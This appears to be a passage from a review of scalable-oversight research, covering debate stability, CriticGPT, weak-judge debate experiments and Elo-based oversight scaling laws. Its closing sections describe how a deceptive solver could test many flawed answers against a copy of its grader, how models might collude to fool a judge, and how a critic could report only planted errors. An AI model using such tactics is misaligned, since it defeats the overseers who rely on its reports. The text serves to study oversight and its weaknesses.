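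For this to work, Alice's argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about the whole. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing, where ρ is fairly small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, which gives ρ = 4.

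A proof is much less stable. If it has q parts and all of them must be right, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as q × ε, so ρ equals q. This removes the protocol's main advantage, because the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds of splitting. Three rounds of splitting into 10 claims each produce 1,000 statements at the bottom. With ρ = 4, training would need on the order of 64 debates, but a proof with ρ = 10 would need about 1,000, or one for every statement.

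Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mathematical proofs may need separate treatment, with Lean checking the mathematical claims and debate handling the rest. When Alice has only an unstable argument, their protocol rejects it even if it is correct. An overseer might accept that for safety, but the protocol would reject many of the solutions that the location benchmarks test.

The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, and the bound on his size includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when q, the number of claims per round, is 10. Training might find a much smaller Bob, but the researchers leave that to future experiments.

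An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version uses the new definition.

### Critics for human reviewers

In a simpler scheme, a model points out possible errors and a person checks them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage, so the reviewer knows where to check.

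To create training data for CriticGPT, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and then rated critiques of it. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did on their own, although the contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

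Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, and their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. They often deleted its comments but less often added new ones, which suggests they were better at checking a reported error than at finding one CriticGPT had missed.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. Contractors who reviewed the flagged answers with CriticGPT's critiques lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference may come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

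These models are now far out of date, and the critic was from the same generation as the model it checked. The programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that are spread over many lines and hard to locate, which are the ones a human reviewer would most need help with.

### When debate helps a weak judge

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had a model propose an answer to a programming or logic problem. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, argued that the answer was right or wrong, and a much weaker model gave the verdict. For comparison, the weaker model also judged "consultancies", where it heard only the proposer defending its answer.

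The table shows how often each model solved the problems itself and how much higher the judge's score was with debate than with consultancy. The score is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached the right verdict.

| Debater → judge | Problems solved alone | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
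|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% → 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 63% → 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 (logic) | 61% → 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% → 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% → 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped three of the five judges, mostly by making them accept fewer wrong answers. The capability gap does not explain which three, since debate helped across gaps of 9, 32 and 50 points and made no difference across gaps of 9 and 13.

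Elasky and colleagues also found that where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic had little advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without checking it.

In one successful case, the task was to build a tree, a branching structure of n connected points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The proposed program rejected s only if it was less than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, so with three points, a sum of 3 is impossible because the minimum is 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program. Without the critic, the judge had tried only the supplied examples and a trivial case, and accepted the program.

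In one failed case, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, received a correct critique that a program gave the wrong answer for n = 0. It accepted the program with high confidence, on the false grounds that the program handled zero separately. The failure was entirely the judge's, since the critic had located the error exactly and made it easy to test.

A single objection gave nearly all the benefit. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals in the three successful pairs, the verdict stayed the same in 94% to 99% of cases. The paper version, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), therefore recommends having an independent critic check an answer once and giving the result to the judge. But the study has only five pairs, and the gain for Qwen3.5-35B shrank when the researchers used a simpler prompt.

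*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped human judges correct their mistakes but did not help weaker AI judges do so, so experiments with weak models may underestimate what debate can do for people. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two strong models settle their differences step by step instead of arguing to win. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the strong models, this beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate for stronger ones. A settled disagreement seems to have been easier for the weakest judge to follow than a dispute. However, two models with the same blind spot could agree on a wrong step.

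### Oversight success and the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight falls as the capability gap widens. They had many models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to oversee the other, the Houdini. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess. A Guard with score G beats a Houdini with score H with probability

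1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

so a player who is 400 points ahead wins about 10 games in 11. Each model had separate scores for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

From the fitted trends, they estimated the overseer's chance of success when the other model's general rating is 400 points higher:

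| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate: judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia: identify the one hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code: spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames: stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks far better than the rest, but a judge picking a side at random would be right 50% of the time. The estimates also assume that the overseer is allowed to use a chain of models, each checking a slightly stronger one, wherever that improves the odds.

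The numbers depend heavily on the fitted trends. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half of their games against the weakest Guards, so the 10% seems to come from extending the trend to models stronger than those tested. None of the games measures whether the overseer found the exact wrong step. The results support the finding that weaker overseers do worse against stronger models, but they don't show how often an overseer would locate the wrong step at any particular capability gap.

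### Reasoning that did not produce the answer

A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, so an error in the text may reveal little about the answer. In the experiments by Phan and colleagues (2026) described earlier, models often gave the right answer despite a planted arithmetic error, without mentioning that they had corrected it.

Elasky and colleagues noticed something similar with mathematics. In pilot debates, solutions with illogical steps often ended in the right answer. Because the models might have memorised the answers, the researchers collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, but the same thing happened. A critic could therefore prove that a step was false even though the judge, who had to rule only on the final answer, would be right to accept that answer. These observations come from pilot work, so they don't show how common the problem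 is.

For proofs, a good reply is that if every step follows from the earlier ones, the conclusion is true however the model arrived at it. For example, Lean's kernel could check the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, described earlier, without any information about how Claude found it. Barnes and Christiano note that even an honest debater may need to present an argument that differs from its own reasoning, because it may have relied on intuitions that the judge does not share.

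This reply works only when the text is a complete argument for the conclusion. A wrong step shows that the argument fails, but the answer may still be right, so an overseer who wants a reliable answer should ask for a proof and judge that. An agent's text may instead explain why it deleted a file or sent an email. Every step of that explanation can be sensible even if it leaves out the real cause of the action, so the overseer also has to check what the agent did.

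### Errors that a model hides deliberately

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify contain unintentional mistakes by models. A deceptive model could choose errors that its overseer is likely to miss. Suppose a grader catches 90% of flawed solutions, and a solver can write 20 flawed versions and test each one on a copy of the grader. If the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one version will pass (1 − 0.9^20), and the solver can submit that one. A high catch rate on unintentional mistakes therefore offers little protection against such a solver.

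Some datasets come closer to testing this. The science questions in FindTheFlaws include wrong solutions that experts revised to fool non-experts. OpenAI asked the contractors who inserted bugs for CriticGPT to make sure a critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find. But people did much of the hiding in both cases, so the results do not show how well a strong model could hide its own errors.

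In Backdoor Code, the models themselves hid the faults. The Houdini had to change a program so that it still passed its tests but gave a wrong output on an input the Houdini chose. Stronger models produced working backdoors more often, but these were no harder for the Guards to detect. This is mildly encouraging, although Engels and colleagues say that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person. The models were also following a prompt and had not been trained to deceive a particular Guard.

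Training can unintentionally teach debaters to exploit a weaker judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2026 experiment in which reinforcement learning with such a judge had this effect, though it also made the debaters more accurate at mathematics.

A second model protects the overseer against hidden errors only if it reports them. Refereed delegation therefore requires one server to be honest. Debate instead rewards models for winning, but Engels and colleagues warn that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. A critic that is a copy of the solver may share its aims as well as its blind spots. An overseer could test a critic by planting errors in the solver's work and counting how many the critic reports, but a capable critic might recognise the planted errors and report only those.
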